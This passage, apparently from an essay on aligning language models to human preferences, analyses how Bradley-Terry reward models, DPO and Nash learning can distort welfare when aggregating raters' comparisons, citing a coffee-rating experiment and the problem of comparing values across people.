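If nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C, Bradley-Terry gives B a higher reward than A. This is harmless if the model can switch to C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the limit on drift keeps it from learning to, training moves the model from A to B, even though A is worth more than six times as much on average and would beat B 71% of the time. In the worst case, this loss grows exponentially with b. DPO has the same weakness. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares the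 replies the model is allowed to give.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower in real populations. Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that took account of which groups each person belonged to reduced this to 1.08. The method works best when the members of a group share a favourite, and distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark for each group is a single policy for all its members. If half the users value only one reply and half value only another, any fixed policy averages 0.5, while giving each user the reply they value averages 1. However, Brodkey and colleagues measured welfare with the coffee ratings themselves, so they assumed that a point on one person's scale is worth the same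 as a point on another's.

The theorems also assume a common unit. If b is the same for everyone, one JND is worth 1.10 / b to every user, which is Edgeworth's assumption in modern notation. Very little can be proved without any assumptions about how people's values compare. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that in that case no deterministic voting rule has any bound on its distortion, and that with many voters the best random rule picks each candidate with equal probability. The theorems therefore show that pooled choices can miss the best average outcome even if a JND is worth the same to everyone, but they are not evidence that it is.

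Asking each rater for more than one comparison would recover some of the lost information, because it helps distinguish a group of indifferent people from a divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, and a developer could then maximise the average, the product or any other combination of raters' values. But the comparisons identify each person's values multiplied by b, so a developer who wants the average still has to decide whether the people who choose most consistently also care most.
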